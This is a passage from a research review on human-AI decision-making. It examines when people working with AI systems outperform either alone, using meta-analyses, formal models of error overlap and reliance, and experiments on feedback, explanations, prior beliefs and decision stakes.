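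The results where the machine was better had a variance of 1.25, no smaller than that of the whole set. If these effects follow a bell curve, about a third of them are positive. Knowing that the machine is better therefore lowers the expected synergy but hardly narrows the range of likely results. This analysis recorded only which of the two was ahead, and the size of the gap might narrow the range more.

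### Does the pattern hold for generative AI?

In the update of October 26, 2026, AI agents searched for papers, decided which to include and extracted the numbers. Vaccaro and colleagues limited the update to generative AI, such as chatbots, and excluded simple predictive models and machines with scripted answers. These limits would exclude Lai and Tan's classifier and the scripted machine that Cabrera and colleagues used, so the update tests whether the earlier pattern holds for a different kind of machine.

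The two averages held up, at 0.53 (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.61) for augmentation and −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) for synergy. The synergy average comes from 54 experiments, and it is −0.20 without the eight most unusual ones.

Whether the person or the machine was better alone again predicted augmentation. People gained a lot when the machine was stronger, but showed no clear gain when they were the stronger one. In that case, augmentation and synergy are the same measure, because both compare the human-AI combination with the person alone. Vaccaro and colleagues analyzed the 121 results of this kind separately in 2024 and got 0.39 for both. If people who outperform generative AI don't clearly gain from using it, they don't clearly achieve synergy either, so the positive 2024 figure may not apply to newer machines.

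The update also differs from the 2024 analysis on explanations, which it links to greater augmentation. It links dividing the work between person and machine to both augmentation and synergy. The 2024 analysis had only four results on that question. Vaccaro and colleagues treat these links as ideas to test, because they again examined each factor separately and did not correct for the number of comparisons.

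The agents may also have made errors. A second AI agent, built on another company's model, rechecked samples of 30 papers at each stage. It agreed with 90% of the decisions based on abstracts and 83% of those based on full papers, and found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. The researchers also checked equally small samples themselves.

### How much comes from the choice of baseline?

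Part of the pooled pattern follows from the definition of synergy. When the machine is better, any score between the person's and the machine's counts as augmentation without synergy, which people can get by sometimes copying the machine. In *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Steyvers and Kumar (2024) argue that many studies found augmentation mainly because the machine was more accurate than the people, who could have improved by always following it.

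Copying the machine at random could explain why people gained 0.74 where the machine was better and still fell 0.54 short of it. It can't explain the positive synergy where people were better, because copying a weaker machine at random would have left them worse off than working alone. The positive average suggests they were at least somewhat selective about when to follow it. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine, but the meta-analysis didn't measure those judgments.

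Using the better of two scores as the baseline also makes synergy look slightly worse than it is. Suppose a person and a machine are both truly 75% accurate, and each measured score is typically off by 2 points. The higher of the two scores will average about 76%, so a team that is also 75% accurate will appear about a point worse than the baseline. This bias is largest when the person and machine are closely matched. It would lower the estimate of synergy where people outperform machines, so it can't explain why that estimate is positive.

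For augmentation, bias from how Vaccaro and colleagues sorted the results may exaggerate the difference between the two groups, 0.74 versus 0.40. If the people working alone happen to do badly in an experiment, that experiment is more likely to be counted as one where the machine was better, and the gain from the machine's help will also look larger.

### Three tasks with the same machine accuracy

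Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate their explanation with the experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, in which the machine was equally accurate on every task. In the fake-review task, people alone were 18 points less accurate than the machine, and they still did worse than it when given its answers and notes about its weaknesses. In the bird task, people alone were 8 points more accurate than the machine, and the same kind of help produced synergy.

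The satellite images fit this pattern less well. People outperformed the machine by about twice as much there as on the birds, yet the help made no significant difference. Cabrera and colleagues think there was too little room for improvement. People may therefore need to outperform the machine for the help to make a difference, but not by so much that its advice is useless to them.

Each task had 30 items. The machine made one mistake on the 20 ordinary items, three on one group of five, and four on another. The notes appeared only on the two groups of five, which in the review task were very short reviews and reviews with many exclamation marks.

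On the reviews, most of the improvement came from the 20 ordinary items, where people followed the machine more often. They did not do significantly better on the items with notes. On the birds, people who saw only the machine's answer were worse at telling two kinds of woodpecker apart than people with no help, and the notes prevented that loss.

Synergy was also possible on the reviews despite the 18-point margin, but people didn't achieve it. If a machine is right only 20% of the time on a task with two answers, the opposite of its answer is right 80% of the time. Someone with no skill at spotting fake reviews could have scored 19 + 3 + 4 = 26 out of 30, or 87%, by following the machine on the ordinary reviews and reversing its answer whenever a note appeared. Cabrera and colleagues suspect that people didn't know whether to overrule the machine even when they knew it was probably wrong.

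### Why the margin is not enough

Suppose a person and a machine each work alone on a task with two possible answers. Let *a* be the share of cases that only the person gets right, and *b* the share that only the machine gets right. The performance margin is *b* − *a*, because the cases that both get right add equally to their scores.

When the person and the machine agree, the final answer is normally the one they share, so the machine's advice matters only when they disagree. Let *r* be how often the person follows the machine when only the machine is right, and *o* how often the person follows it when only the person is right.

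Compared with the machine alone, the person corrects *a*(1 − *o*) of the cases and spoils *b*(1 − *r*). The person with the machine beats the machine only if

*a*(1 − *o*) > *b*(1 − *r*).

The margin determines the difference between *a* and *b*, but not their sizes. Suppose that on two tasks, people are right 60% of the time and the machine is right 80% of the time. On both tasks, people follow the machine in 80% of the cases where only it is right (*r* = 0.8) and in 40% of the cases where only they are right (*o* = 0.4).

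| | First task | Second task |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 55% | 45% |
| Only the person right (*a*) | 5% | 15% |
| Only the machine right (*b*) | 25% | 35% |
| Both wrong | 15% | 5% |
| Person alone | 60% | 60% |
| Machine alone | 80% | 80% |
| Person with the machine | 78% | 82% |

On the first task, the person corrects 3% of the cases and spoils 5%, so the final score is 2 points below the machine's. On the second, the person corrects 9% and spoils 7%, so the final score is 2 points above it. Only the second task shows synergy, even though the margin is 20 points on both tasks and people rely on the machine in the same way. At these rates of reliance, the break-even point is *a* = 10% and *b* = 30%.

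A wide margin still makes synergy harder. On the hotel reviews, people scored 51% and the machine 87%. The machine was wrong on 13% of the reviews, so *a* is at most 13%, which would make *b* 49%. Even in that best case, there are almost four times as many right answers to spoil as wrong ones to correct. To beat the machine, people who disagree with it would have to reject its wrong answers at almost four times the rate they reject its right ones. If people's mistakes were independent of the machine's, they would have to do so at more than six times the rate.

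When the person is better alone, synergy requires *br* > *ao*. Suppose people are right 80% of the time and the machine 60%, with only the person right in 25% of cases (*a*) and only the machine right in 5% (*b*). If people follow the machine at the same rates as before, they gain 4 percentage points and lose 10. For a net gain, they would have to follow it in fewer than 16% of the cases where only they are right. Vaccaro and colleagues found synergy in 2024 where people were better alone, which would be surprising if people relied on weak and strong machines in the same way.

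Researchers can measure *a* and *b* before an experiment by giving people and the machine the same cases and comparing their answers case by case. This takes no more data than measuring the margin, but researchers have to keep the individual answers as well as the averages. They can't measure *r* and *o* until people see the machine's advice, so a framework would have to predict them from something else. The formula also counts every mistake equally, but the margin can reverse if one kind of error is more serious than another.

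### Do people and machines make the same mistakes?

In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) measured this overlap by having 145 people and several image-recognition networks classify distorted photographs of 16 kinds of object. They estimated the correlation between each pair's judgments, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match. It was about 0.7 for two people, 0.65 to 0.75 for two networks, and only 0.4 for a person and a network.

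A less correlated partner is more useful because its mistakes are more likely to fall on different cases. In the model that Steyvers and colleagues used, the strength of a judgment is how clearly it points to the right answer compared with the noise in it. If *h* is the person's strength, *m* the machine's and *ρ* their correlation, the best combination of the two has a strength of

√[(*h*² + *m*² − 2*ρhm*) / (1 − *ρ*²)].

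Two equally good people with a correlation of 0.7 are together about 8% stronger than either alone. A person and an equally good machine with a correlation of 0.4 are about 20% stronger. At that correlation, the machine would be a better partner than a second person as long as its strength was at least 79% of the person's. If the machine and the person had no correlation, 42% would be enough.

The correlation between a person's and a machine's judgments determines how much their performance can differ while they still make a better pair than two people or two machines. Steyvers and colleagues found that the two had to perform at fairly similar levels, and that they would still have to if their judgments were unrelated, although the gap could then be larger.

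In these statistical combinations, a computer weighted each judgment by its confidence. An ideal combination never does worse than its better member, so the losses in the meta-analyses must come at least partly from how people use advice, as when the radiologists counted the same evidence twice.

*Complementarity in human-AI collaboration* (Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of overlap between human and machine errors when people make the final decision. In the experiment, 144 people classified 15 of the distorted photographs, first alone and then with a machine's answer. One group saw answers from a machine that tended to fail on the same images as people, and the other group saw answers from a machine that tended to fail on images people found easy. Both machines were right on 11 of the 15 images.

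| | Similar mistakes | Different mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 70% | 70% |
| Machine alone | 73% | 73% |
| Only the person right (*a*) | 6% | 25% |
| People with the machine | 75% | 85% |

The machine alone outperformed people alone by almost the same margin in both groups, but people working with the machine beat the machine alone by 2 points in one group and 12 in the other. Both groups therefore achieved synergy, even though the pooled average is negative when the machine is better alone.

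The second group had more of the machine's mistakes to correct and also corrected a larger share of them, 89% compared with 58%. Perhaps the mistakes this group saw were easier to notice because they were on images that people found easy. If so, overlap affects reliance too, and researchers can't treat *o* as a habit that stays the same across tasks. The experiment used only 15 images, which the researchers selected to create the contrast, so it doesn't show how much overlap varies between real tasks.

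People and machines may also make different mistakes because they have different information. In another experiment, Hemmer and colleagues asked people to estimate house prices with help from a machine that couldn't see photographs of the houses. The machine's average error was about $163,000. People who also lacked the photographs were not significantly more accurate with its help than the machine was alone. People who had the photographs cut the average error to about $148,000. The photographs also made people more accurate on their own, so the experiment changed both the gap between human and machine performance and the overlap in their mistakes.

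### When the margin stays about the same

*Roles of Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Humans* (Fügener, Walzner and Gupta, 2025) treats each piece of work, such as a single image, as a separate task, and distinguishes between-task from within-task complementarity. Between-task complementarity, which roughly determines *a* and *b*, is high when people do well on the pieces that are hard for a machine. Within-task complementarity, which depends on *r* and *o*, is high when people can tell whether the advice on a particular piece is right.

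If people's and the machine's mistakes on an image are independent, *b*/*a* equals the machine's odds of being right divided by the person's. If the machine is right 80% of the time (odds of 4 to 1) and the person 60% (1.5 to 1), the ratio is about 2.7. Fügener and colleagues prove that the machine alone does better than the person with the machine when the ratio is greater than (1 − *o*)/(1 − *r*). With the rates of reliance used in the table of two tasks, that threshold is 3, so the person with the machine is right 80.8% of the time, slightly more often than the machine alone. The two tasks in that table fall on either side of this result because people's and the machine's mistakes overlap more than chance would predict in one task and less in the other.

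They then ran simulations with data from an earlier experiment on 100 images, in which 146 people worked alone and 160 saw a machine's answers. The machine was right on 77 of them. The simulations compared subgroups with low and high complementarity of each kind, and cases where the machine was worse or better than people. The figures below are in percentage points.

| | Margin | Augmentation | Synergy |
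|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 8.9 | 11.7 | 2.8 |
| Low between-task complementarity | 9.4 | 8.4 | −1.0 |
| High between-task complementarity | 8.3 | 15.1 | 6.8 |
| Low within-task complementarity | 9.5 | 9.3 | −0.2 |
| High within-task complementarity | 8.3 | 14.3 | 5.9 |
| Machine worse than people | −8.2 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Machine better than people | 25.9 | 21.5 | −4.4 |

In the last two rows, as in the 2024 meta-analysis, people gained more from a better machine but achieved synergy only with a worse one. In the first five rows, the margin stays between 8 and 10 points, yet synergy ranges from −1 to almost 7. The margin matters here, but so do the other two factors.

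The effect of within-task complementarity is partly a matter of definition, because people who can tell good advice from bad will score higher with advice. It is more useful to ask what improves that ability. In the same experiment, another 152 people also saw the machine's certainty level. They gave less weight to its wrong answers, but also slightly less to its right ones, and their accuracy hardly changed.

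### Can feedback change the result?

People might learn when to follow a machine if they found out after each case whether it had been right. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger and colleagues checked how often people got this feedback in the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis. In the typical study, participants had one session with about 30 cases, no practice and no feedback. Only 10 of the papers included conditions with feedback, and these produced 98 of the 370 results.

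| | Synergy without feedback | Synergy with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All results | −0.17 | 0.12 |
| Results with explanations | −0.31 | 0.30 |

Across all results, the evidence that feedback matters is weak. Berger and colleagues estimate an 84% probability that it is linked to higher synergy. Where people also saw explanations of the machine's answers, the data were about 21 times as likely if feedback makes a difference as if it doesn't. Berger and colleagues found no evidence that feedback matters where people saw no explanations.

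Berger and colleagues suggest that people need feedback to learn which explanations they can trust. For example, highlighted words in a review might help someone notice what kind of review the machine gets wrong, but only if they find out that it got some wrong. This could also explain why explanations made no difference on average in the 2024 meta-analysis, where most people who saw them got no feedback.

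The average for combining feedback with explanations comes from only 24 results, and its 95% interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48, so the average synergy could be zero or negative. None of the studies assigned some people to get feedback and others not, so those that gave feedback may have differed in other ways, such as having easier tasks or better participants. Berger and colleagues checked the factors from the original meta-analysis one at a time, and the direction of the results stayed the same, but these checks can't rule out the effects of combined factors or unrecorded differences.

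The analysis could also underestimate learning, because most studies report only an average over all cases, including the early ones. In the three studies for which answers to individual cases were available, people learned to follow a better machine more closely over time, but only when they had some useful sign of when it was right.

Even if experiments confirm the effect, it may not apply to every task. Bail judges and people reading hotel reviews don't normally get feedback on every case, so an experiment that provides it would let participants learn in a way they couldn't in practice. The result might not carry over to a real court or website, even with the same performance margin.

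## How do people's prior beliefs change the result?

People's prior beliefs affect how often they follow a machine, but few experiments have measured whether this makes their final decisions better or worse. The clearest argument that these beliefs affect decision quality is that someone who knows nothing about a task can't tell when the machine is wrong, so they can't do better than the machine.

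Different beliefs can lead to the same decision. Suppose a machine labels a hotel review as fake and highlights the word "Chicago". One reader may reject the label because they think the name of a city is irrelevant, which is a belief about the task. Another may reject it because they think software can't detect lies, which is a belief about the machine. A third may feel sure they can spot fakes without help, which is a belief about their own skill. A tutorial on fake reviews might help the first reader, but it would do little for the second. If an experiment records only final answers, researchers can't tell which belief led a reader to reject the label.

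### What an explanation can add

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, turned Lai and Tan's remark about intuition into a formal argument. Tan was one of the researchers. They start with three concepts:

- The task boundary is the rule that connects each case to its right answer, such as which reviews are really fake.
- The model boundary is the rule that connects each case to the machine's answer.
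- Model error is the set of cases where the two rules disagree.

People have their own ideas of what the right answer is, what the machine will answer, and where the machine goes wrong. Chen and colleagues found 32 experiments that measured people's understanding in studies of explanations, and every measure compared one of these ideas with reality. For example, asking people to guess the machine's answer tests how well they know the model boundary.

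The formal definitions of emulation and discovery depend on how well people know the task boundary. A task is emulation if the person knows the right answer to every case, and discovery if they don't. This is a stricter test for emulation than whether the ground truth comes from human judgment. Radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment often disagreed with the specialists who set the ground truth, so for them the task was at least partly discovery. Naming birds was also at least partly discovery, because people sometimes got it wrong. A machine can't make anyone more accurate on a pure emulation task, because they already get everything right. Chen and colleagues treat the two types as ends of a continuous scale, on which any task where people make mistakes involves some discovery.

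Chen and colleagues' main result is about explanations that software derives only from the model, such as highlights on the words that most influenced its answer. These highlights can help people guess the model's answer if they haven't seen it. Once people have seen the answer, the highlights can bring them closer to the truth only by adding information about the truth that the answer lacks. Chen and colleagues assume that the answer is already the best the model can give, so nothing else in the model could improve it. Under this assumption, the highlights add no information about the right answer or the model's errors unless the person brings intuitions about the task.

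Without such intuitions, people do best by following the machine on every case. They then get the same score as the machine, so synergy is impossible.

Chen and colleagues illustrate this with an alien who knows no human language and has to sort texts by topic. The machine labels a text "sports" and highlights "basketball". The alien can learn that the machine connects that string of symbols with that label, but it doesn't know what basketball is, so it can't use the highlight to judge whether the text is really about sports. A human who sees the same highlight might use their knowledge of the world to notice that the text is about a politician who once played basketball, and correct the label.

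Intuitions can help people notice that a machine used irrelevant information, or that it used relevant information in the wrong direction. For example, someone who believes that education makes reoffending less likely would doubt a prediction that a defendant will reoffend because they are well educated. An explanation might also teach people something new about the task that they can use on later cases.

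### Do the assumptions hold?

The assumption that the machine's answer contains all of its information often fails, because many machines show a label without the probability that the label is correct. Suppose a machine labels 100 reviews fake, with an accurate probability of 90% for 50 of them and 60% for the rest, so 45 + 30 = 75 of the reviews are fake. An alien who only wants to be right as often as possible should accept all 100 labels, with or without the probabilities.

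Suppose that accusing an honest reviewer counts as 2 points of loss and missing a fake counts as 1. Accepting every label leads to 25 false accusations, for a loss of 50. An alien who sees the certainty figures can accept only the 50 more certain labels, which leads to 5 false accusations and 30 missed fakes, for a loss of 40. The alien has no intuitions, so this improvement comes entirely from the machine's certainty figures. The theorem holds again if the machine shows its full probability instead of a label.

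The theorem also doesn't cover explanations that use the correct answers as well as the model. For example, someone has to check a model's answers before people can be told that it is 87% accurate or, as in the experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, which kinds of case it gets wrong. Chen and colleagues recommend giving people more information of this kind, such as the model's accuracy when "Chicago" is an important word.

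The result describes the best that a rational person could do, and real people usually do worse. Even uninformative explanations, such as the random highlights tested in 2019, can raise accuracy. This is consistent with the theorem, because people who more often follow a machine that outperforms them get closer to its score without passing it.

The theorem is arguably true almost by definition. Chen and colleagues use "intuition" for anything a person knows or believes about the task, including professional knowledge, so it is no surprise that people without any can't improve on the machine. It also leaves open which intuitions help, and by how much. Its practical value is in showing that experiments on explanations have left out what participants believe about the task. Without knowing this, researchers can't predict whether an explanation will help, and they will struggle to explain why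 it helped on one task and failed on another.

### Taking intuitions away

To test whether intuitions matter, Chen and colleagues asked 242 online participants to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Each participant saw eight invented profiles, along with a prediction and the feature supposedly most important to it. The researchers had scripted both but presented them as an AI's output.

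One group of 136 participants saw profiles that gave a person's education and age. The other 106 saw the same profiles with these labels replaced by "feature A" and "feature B", so they had little basis for an opinion. Participants agreed with the machine 54% of the time when they saw the real labels and 71% of the time when they saw the anonymous ones. Chen and colleagues conclude that people rely more on a machine when they have no intuitions about the task.

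There are two reasons to doubt this result. First, an appendix to the paper lists the anonymous group's agreement for each type of profile as between 39% and 49%, so the average can't be 71%. If the appendix is right and measures the same thing, the result is reversed. Second, the two groups differed in more than their intuitions. Only the anonymous group read that the AI used a neural network to produce the features, which may have made the AI seem more sophisticated, and only the other group answered questions about income beforehand.

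The rest of the analysis covers 70 participants who said beforehand that income rises with both education and age, and that education matters more. Every profile showed either a young person with a master's degree or a middle-aged person with only a middle school education. These participants would therefore expect the young person to earn more.

| Machine's prediction | Reason given: education | Reason given: age |
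|---|---|---|
| What they would expect | 91% agreed | 84% agreed |
| The opposite | 22% agreed | 25% agreed |

The top row is the best evidence that explanations work through people's intuitions. The predictions were the same, but people agreed with them less often when the explanation was odd, such as that someone would earn a lot because they were 24. The 7-point difference was statistically significant (p = 0.017).

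The difference between the rows is much larger, but Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show that explanations matter, because people who ignored the machine completely would also have agreed with expected predictions and disagreed with unexpected ones. A sensible reason also did little to increase agreement with an unexpected prediction. Predicting a low income because someone is young is more plausible than predicting it because they have a master's degree, yet agreement was only 3 points higher.

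The experiment shows that beliefs affect how often people follow advice, but it can't show whether intuitions help them follow it in the right cases. The people described in the cases were invented and had no real income to check decisions against, so the researchers could measure only agreement with the advice.

### Tasks that people feel they know

*Are Explanations Helpful?* (Wang and Yin, 2021) compared two real tasks. In one, 782 people predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. In the other, 561 people predicted whether spruce or fir was the main kind of tree in an area. In a pilot study, 83% of participants said they knew more about reoffending than about forests.

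Each person judged 32 cases. They made their own prediction, saw the machine's, and then made a final one. Some saw no explanation. Others saw which features most influenced the machine's predictions in general, how much each feature contributed to the prediction, similar past cases, or what would have to change for the machine to predict the opposite.

Wang and Yin tested whether explanations helped people understand the model, recognize when it was uncertain, and trust it in line with its reliability. *Are Explanations Helpful?* reports that many of the explanations did none of these in the forest task. In the reoffending task, showing how much each feature contributed helped in more of these ways than the other explanations did. Showing what would reverse the prediction didn't seem to improve trust, although researchers think it resembles the way people explain decisions to each other.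 *Effects of Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, a journal paper with three experiments, reports the same pattern, including with a more complex model.

This is what we would expect from Chen and colleagues' argument, since people need some idea of how a task works to check a machine's reasons. But comparing two tasks can't isolate the effect of knowledge, because the tasks differ in other ways. Reoffending concerns human behavior and forest cover concerns soil and terrain, and the features may be easier to interpret in one task than in the other. Participants also rated their own knowledge, and someone who feels familiar with crime from the news may still have wrong ideas about reoffending.

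*Watch Out for Updates* (Wang and Yin, 2023) used a different pair of tasks. People judged whether mushrooms are poisonous, which most know little about, and whether borrowers will default, which they know more about. Halfway through, the machine's explanations changed while its recommendations stayed the same for everyone. On loans, people reported more trust when the new explanations fitted common knowledge better, and less when they fitted worse. There was no reliable evidence on either task that the change affected how often people followed the machine. Someone who measures only reported trust could therefore think that a belief has changed people's decisions when it has changed only their opinion of the machine.

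### Which tasks do people trust machines with?

People also have expectations about what machines are good at. *Let the Machine Decide* (Castelo, Bos and Lehmann, 2019) summarizes six experiments with more than 56,000 participants. It reports that people trust algorithms more on tasks that seem objective, or based on measurable facts, than on tasks that seem to depend on opinion or intuition.

In an experiment with online advertisements, about 2.1% of people clicked on an ad for dating advice from a human, compared with 0.5% for advice from an algorithm. For financial advice, the figures were 1.8% and 1.6%, which the researchers treat as no real difference.

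People rely on an algorithm more when a task seems objective, and a few sentences can change how objective it seems. In another experiment, people predicted the value of a stock index with an algorithm's help. Some first read that stock prices depend on numerical indicators, and others read that prices depend on feelings and intuition. On the researchers' scale, reliance on the algorithm was 0.41 with the numerical description and 0.22 with the emotional one. The gap nearly disappeared (0.40 and 0.36) among people who had first read that algorithms can create art and music and understand emotions. Boston University's *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* reports a similar effect for dating advice, where people were more likely to click on the algorithm's ad when it presented data as the best way to choose a partner.

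A framework therefore can't predict this kind of trust from the task alone. Predicting a stock index has a right answer however anyone describes it, so Lai and colleagues would call it objective in both conditions. Bail decisions could be especially sensitive to wording, because a hearing can look like a calculation of risk or a judgment of character.

Clicking on an ad is also very different from making a decision while seeing a machine's answer. *Algorithm appreciation: People prefer algorithmic to human judgment* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) seems to contradict the usual view that people distrust algorithms. Logg and colleagues point out that an influential paper on this distrust tested whether people choose an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, but later researchers wrongly cite it as evidence about how often people use algorithms in general.

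### Has everyday use changed these beliefs?

The 2019 experiments came before most people had used a chatbot, so their results may be out of date. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, asked people online to evaluate answers to objective and subjective economic questions, and varied what they knew about whether a human or an algorithm had written each answer. Participants did not systematically favor the human answers.

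This could mean that people have become used to machines that write, but the study can't show a change over time. Its task and measure differ from those of the 2019 experiments, and people may be less distrustful when judging an answer that has already been written than when choosing an adviser. Logg and colleagues also reported a preference for algorithms years before chatbots became common. To find out whether beliefs have shifted, researchers would have to repeat one of the older experiments with the same materials and similar participants.

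Antoniou also separates two reasons people avoid algorithms. They may believe an algorithm is less able, or they may dislike choosing one even when they think it is just as good. Evidence of the algorithm's accuracy should change only the belief.

### How people generalize from a machine's answers

Most people learn what a machine can do by trying it a few times and guessing the rest. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied these guesses in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* They asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how a model had answered a different question, and then asked for the estimate again. They collected 18,972 pairs of before-and-after estimates on questions from 79 tasks, including law, chemistry and logic puzzles.

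Most randomly chosen pairs of questions didn't change anyone's estimate, so the researchers looked for pairs that would. They then trained BERT to predict whether a person would change their mind, given the two questions and whether the model got the first one right. BERT scored 0.81, compared with 0.60 for a simpler method that ignored the text and 0.5 for guessing. People's generalizations therefore follow patterns, and researchers can predict them for questions nobody has asked about.

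Mistakes influenced people's estimates more than successes did. According to BERT's predictions for 10,000 random pairs, the average chance that a person would change their estimate was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. A wrong answer to an easy question was especially damaging, because it made people doubt that the model could answer a harder one.

That is reasonable for human experts, but language models can fail on easy questions and succeed on hard ones. In one example, people became more confident that a model could do basic arithmetic after it correctly calculated a quantity in economics, but it got the arithmetic wrong.

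A more capable model can produce worse results. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. Suppose a user has 100 questions of each of the three types. They soon learn the arithmetic model's limits, ask it only the 100 arithmetic questions, and get every answer right. The second model impresses them, so they ask it all 300 questions and get wrong answers to the 100 single-variable ones.

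Vafa and colleagues looked for this effect in eight real models by comparing each model's answers with the beliefs that BERT predicted people would have. Their score runs from 0 to 1 and depends on how sure someone wants to be before using the model. GPT-4 had the highest score of the eight, 0.57, for a person who requires 50% confidence, but the lowest for a person who requires 99%. The researchers conclude that where mistakes are serious, larger models can give people false confidence.

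The evidence for that conclusion is fairly weak. At the 99% level, all eight models scored between 0.379 and 0.392, and at 90% GPT-4 was still the best. Also, the beliefs in this part of the study are BERT's predictions after a single answer, while regular users see hundreds of answers. Vafa and colleagues expect that people's generalizations may change as they understand language models better, and recommend collecting new data over time.

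Where people expect a machine to fail probably affects how well they use it. In a study by Hemmer and colleagues, for example, participants corrected more of a machine's mistakes on images that people found easy. Wang and Yin cite a study by Bansal and colleagues in which an update caused a machine to make mistakes on cases it used to get right. People who had learned where to trust the old version then made significantly worse decisions.

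### Beliefs about one's own skill

A person who disagrees with a machine has to compare its accuracy with their own. On the hotel reviews, the machine was right 87% of the time and people were right 51% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the odds that the machine is right in a disagreement are its odds of being right divided by the person's, which gives a probability of about 87%. A person who knows both figures should therefore nearly always accept the machine's answer. But a person who knows the machine's accuracy and believes their own is 90% will calculate that the machine is right in only about 43% of disagreements, and will keep their own answer. Their logic is sound and their belief about the machine is correct, but they will still score close to 51% because they overestimate themselves.

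There is less evidence on these beliefs than on the others. In Green and Chen's study of risk scores, online workers were poor at judging both their own accuracy and the score's, so at least on that task, people often lacked the accurate estimates they needed to compare the two. Wang and Yin's pilot asked people which task they knew more about, not how accurate they thought they were.

### Measuring beliefs before an experiment

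Researchers can measure each of these beliefs in advance. For beliefs about the task, they can use short questionnaires like the one in the income experiment, which asked how education and age relate to income and which of the two matters more. A version for hotel reviews might list words and ask whether each suggests a genuine review or a fake. It should also ask how common fakes are, a belief that decision theory represents as a prior probability. Someone who assumes most reviews are honest may be right about the reviews they normally read but wrong about an experiment in which half are fake.

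The easiest way to measure people's beliefs about the machine is to ask how likely it is to be right on particular cases, as Vafa and colleagues did, and compare the estimates with its real answers. General questions about trust are less useful, since people may not act on what they say. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) contrasts the stated attitudes that Castelo and colleagues studied with an earlier experiment in which people bet on the predictions of a human or an algorithm. Its own subjects were language models, so its results are not evidence about people, but researchers could ask the same participants both to state their attitudes and to place bets.

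Researchers can measure people's beliefs about their own skill by having them judge some cases alone and then guess how many they got right. The guess minus the actual score measures their overconfidence.

Measuring people's beliefs can affect the result, though. Asking whether education matters more than age may make people pay more attention to education. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) distinguishes experiments that show the machine's suggestion immediately from those that ask for the person's own decision first. Asking first reveals what the person thought, but they may then be reluctant to abandon their answer. Wang and Yin avoided this problem in their loan experiment by measuring common beliefs in a separate pilot study. But a pilot gives only the typical belief, so researchers can't connect one person's beliefs to that person's decisions.

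Beliefs about the task also need two scores, one for true intuitions and one for false ones. Suppose a machine is right on 80 of 100 cases, and people follow it unless an intuition leads them to the opposite answer. True intuitions lead them to correct 10 of its 20 mistakes, and false ones lead them to reject 10 of its 80 right answers. People still get 80 cases right, so a single accuracy score would not show either effect.

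| Person's intuitions | Mistakes corrected | Right answers rejected | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| True only | 10 | 0 | 90 |
| False only | 0 | 10 | 70 |
| Both | 10 | 10 | 80 |

If a single score for "prior knowledge" subtracted false intuitions from true ones, a person with both kinds would get the same score as a person with none. Their final scores are also the same, so a researcher might conclude that intuitions don't matter. But a tutorial that corrected the false intuitions would raise the first person's final score to 90 and leave the second's unchanged. Counting intuitions without checking whether they are true would be no better, because someone with only true intuitions and someone with only false ones would be rated equally knowledgeable.

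Using a machine may also strengthen people's false intuitions. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) warn in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* that interactive explanations can reinforce human biases and so do little to improve performance.

Whether an intuition is correct depends on the data. Chen and colleagues use "Chicago" as an example of a word that people know shouldn't matter, so a prediction based on it is more likely to be wrong. But they later explain that the word is a sign of a fake review in the hotel dataset, so a reader who acted on that intuition would reject correct predictions. The same intuition might be correct on a website where the fakes came from people who knew the city. Researchers would therefore have to score beliefs against the ground truth of each task, and couldn't assume that a score from one set of reviews would hold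 for another.

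## What do the stakes change?

Stakes determine how much each kind of mistake matters, which can change whether the person or the machine is better at a task. They can also put pressure on the person deciding. When researchers raised that pressure, people followed a machine's wrong answers less often in some experiments and more often in another.

The harm an error causes is easy to confuse with the pressure to avoid it. A missed cancer harms the patient equally whether or not anyone blames the doctor. Fear of a lawsuit may change what the doctor decides without changing which decision is best for the patient.

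### When is it worth acting?

A judge makes a false alarm, or false positive, by jailing someone who would have behaved well, and a miss, or false negative, by releasing someone who then commits a crime. Let c_FP and c_FN be the costs of a false alarm and a miss, and let *p* be the probability that there is something to act on, such as a disease or a future crime.

Acting is a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × c_FP. The expected cost of not acting is *p* × c_FN. Acting is therefore cheaper when

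*p* > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

If both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold for acting is a probability of 50%. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9) = 10%, so a doctor should order a biopsy whenever the probability of cancer is above 10%. If a false alarm is twice as bad as a miss, the threshold is 67%.

A miss should count only for the harm that acting would have prevented. If treatment works half the time, a miss that seemed nine times as bad as a false alarm is only 4.5 times as bad, and the risk threshold for treating rises from 10% to 18%. This matters for bail because the Dane County researchers estimated that the judge's choice would change the behavior of only about 5% of defendants.

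### How stakes can reverse the margin

Suppose 10 out of 100 patients have a disease. A machine catches 70% of the sick patients and clears 95% of the healthy ones. A doctor catches 90% of the sick patients and clears 85% of the healthy ones. The third row of the table shows an invented result for the doctor with the machine's help. Costs are in units of one false alarm.

| | Misses | False alarms | Accuracy | Total cost if a miss costs 1 | If a miss costs 4.5 | If a miss costs 10 |
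|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 3 | 4.5 | 92.5% | 7.5 | 18 | 34.5 |
| Doctor alone | 1 | 13.5 | 85.5% | 14.5 | 18 | 23.5 |
| Doctor with the machine | 1 | 9 | 90% | 10 | 13.5 | 19 |

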